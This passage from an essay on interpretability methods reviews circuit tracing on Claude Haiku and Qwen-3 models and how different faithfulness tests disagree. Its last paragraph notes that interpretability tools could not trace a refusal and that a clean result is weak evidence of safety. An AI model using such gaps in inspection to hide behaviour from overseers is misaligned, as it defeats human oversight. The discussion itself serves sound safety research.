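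The measures also differ. One counts matching tokens, another compares directions of change, and the others divide up influence or compare rankings. The additive bound from the air conditioners requires the same distance measure on every link, so it does not apply here. Multiplying 0.8, 0.70 and 0.72 gives 0.40, but the product does not measure anything.

The interventions also differ between steps, whereas they had to match for the rounded numbers. The tests of the local model perturb single token positions, and the pruning scores involve no interventions. The final experiments change whole groups of features, often by large amounts. For example, to make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject the relevant features at six times their usual activation.

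Each chain covers only one prompt. The graph for the Dallas prompt doesn't cover the Oakland prompt, which needs its own error terms and attention patterns. "Haiku finds state capitals in two steps" is therefore a generalisation over many chains with different middle models. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the cases they present are successes, so these accounts don't show how well the method would work on a random prompt.

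### Three tests that accept different explanations

Using a recognised test for every link would not be enough if the tests differed. Three well-known tests for explanations of neural networks each accept some explanations that another rejects:

| Test | What it checks | Example of an explanation it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange interventions | Whether both models give the same output after matching swaps | One with an invented variable that has no effect on the output |
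| Causal scrubbing | Whether the network's output stays the same on average after swaps that the explanation considers harmless | One in which every unit passes on the whole input, so that no swap counts as harmless |
| Locally consistent abstraction | Whether each mechanism gives the right result one step later | One that mentions only one of two identical mechanisms |

The local test rejects the invented variable because no value map makes its mechanism match. The other two tests reject the last explanation if swapping one copy of the mechanism changes the output. Causal scrubbing accepts the explanation in the middle row because no permitted swap could refute it, but the other tests can reject it. Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect, because it treats each path from input to output separately. It can therefore mix more inputs in a single run and may find failures that the others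 miss.

A small chain shows what happens when people mix these tests. A network has two independent inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. Three units, H1, H2 and K, all copy X1. The output is the average of H1 and H2, and nothing uses K. The middle model drops H2 and makes the output a copy of H1. The final model is the same, except that K now copies X2. If the local test uses only ordinary runs, the results are:

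| Link | Local test | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Network to middle model | Passes | Fails |
| Middle model to final model | Fails | Passes |
| Network to final model | Fails | Fails |

The first link passes the local test because H1 and H2 are always equal on ordinary runs. It fails under interchange interventions because changing H1 from 0 to 1 raises the network's output only to ½. The second link fails the local test but passes under interchange interventions, because the mistake about K never reaches the output. The composite fails both tests, even though each link passes one.

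The tests also measure errors differently. Suppose two programs simulate a double pendulum, one with 64-bit numbers and the other with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost identical, so the sum of local errors stays fairly small. But the motion is chaotic, and after enough steps the two simulations end in completely different states. The local replacement model raises a similar concern because its response to a perturbation is reasonably accurate one layer later but much less accurate after several.

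### Intervening in the original network

One can instead test the final account directly, without joining the links. The account of the Dallas prompt amounts to a small causal model in which one variable holds the state and the output is that state's capital. Setting that variable to California should therefore make the answer Sacramento.

Lindsey and colleagues found the California features with a similar prompt about Oakland. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in some other places also worked, although the features for places that aren't US states had to be activated more strongly.

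The swap alone doesn't establish the whole account, because a model that simply associated California with Sacramento would give the same answer. Two other interventions support the account. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku complete the prompt with something other than a capital. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two steps are only part of how Haiku finds the answer.

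Arithmetic allows more precise predictions. In one text, Haiku has to add numbers that end in 6 and 9 to work out a journal's year of publication. Replacing the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9" changed its answer from 1995 to 1998, as the account predicts. Ameisen and colleagues report results for 36 + 59 that fit less well. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if Haiku had added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91.

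The clearest success rate comes from poetry. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku activates features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it begins the next line. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that it plans the last word and writes towards it. They injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. If every poem received both words, 35 of 50 lines did so, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 56% to 81%. One of their printed successes ends in "hare" after an injection of "rabbit", so the count may include close synonyms.

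Few second lines would end in "rabbit" by chance, so 70% is strong evidence that these features can control the ending, but it doesn't measure how often Haiku uses them without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the transcoder missed some.

Some confirmed predictions are not evidence for an account. When researchers change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. Within that range, the feature's direct effect on another feature follows from the same fixed weights used to draw the graph, so the experiment is almost bound to confirm it. The informative results are the indirect effects, where A changes B and B then changes C, and above all the network's output. Ameisen and colleagues also typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, which makes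 a confirmed prediction more likely. Strong injections may also push the network along a pathway it doesn't normally use, like the spurious directions in trained networks.

### A verbal account that was half right elsewhere

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used circuit tracing on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They split the claim about planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the text leading up to that word so that the word fits.

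For rhyming couplets, they suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet chosen at random. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fairly good result, since the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly in only about 60% of couplets without intervention, and it shows that the models plan ahead. When only the vowels had to match, the figures were up to 60% with the intervention and 80% without it.

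To test backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the new line and from the original line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme in both. If the model had written the new line to lead to the new rhyme, that line should have made the rhyme easier to complete, but success was about equally likely with either line. Testing only the final word would have supported the whole account, including backward planning, which failed this test.

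They found better evidence of backward planning in a shorter task. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant". Features for the planned word were already active at "is". Switching them off made the correct article less likely in cases that needed "an", and boosting them fivefold helped in cases where the model had failed. Boosting random features didn't help. There was almost no effect in cases that needed "a", the more common article.

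The features for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, without going through the features for choosing an article. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" features again while holding the model's other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as it helped. This supports the claim that the planned word affects the output through the article features.

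### Hypotheses that are checked at the end

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic present the graphs as hypotheses about the original model and the case studies as evidence that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. They don't claim that the links prove the final account. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. On this view, the intermediate models are a way to find good hypotheses, and it doesn't matter much whether their errors accumulate.

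*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives a further reason to take the experiments seriously. The explanation primarily describes the substitute model, but the answer "Sacramento" comes from the original. If the substitute misrepresented the original, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear.

This is a good defence of the claims the researchers tested, but not of the rest of a diagram, or of the conclusion that a mechanism is absent because the graph doesn't show it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled request to write malware, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn that finding nothing dangerous in a model with their method is only very modest evidence that the model is safe.
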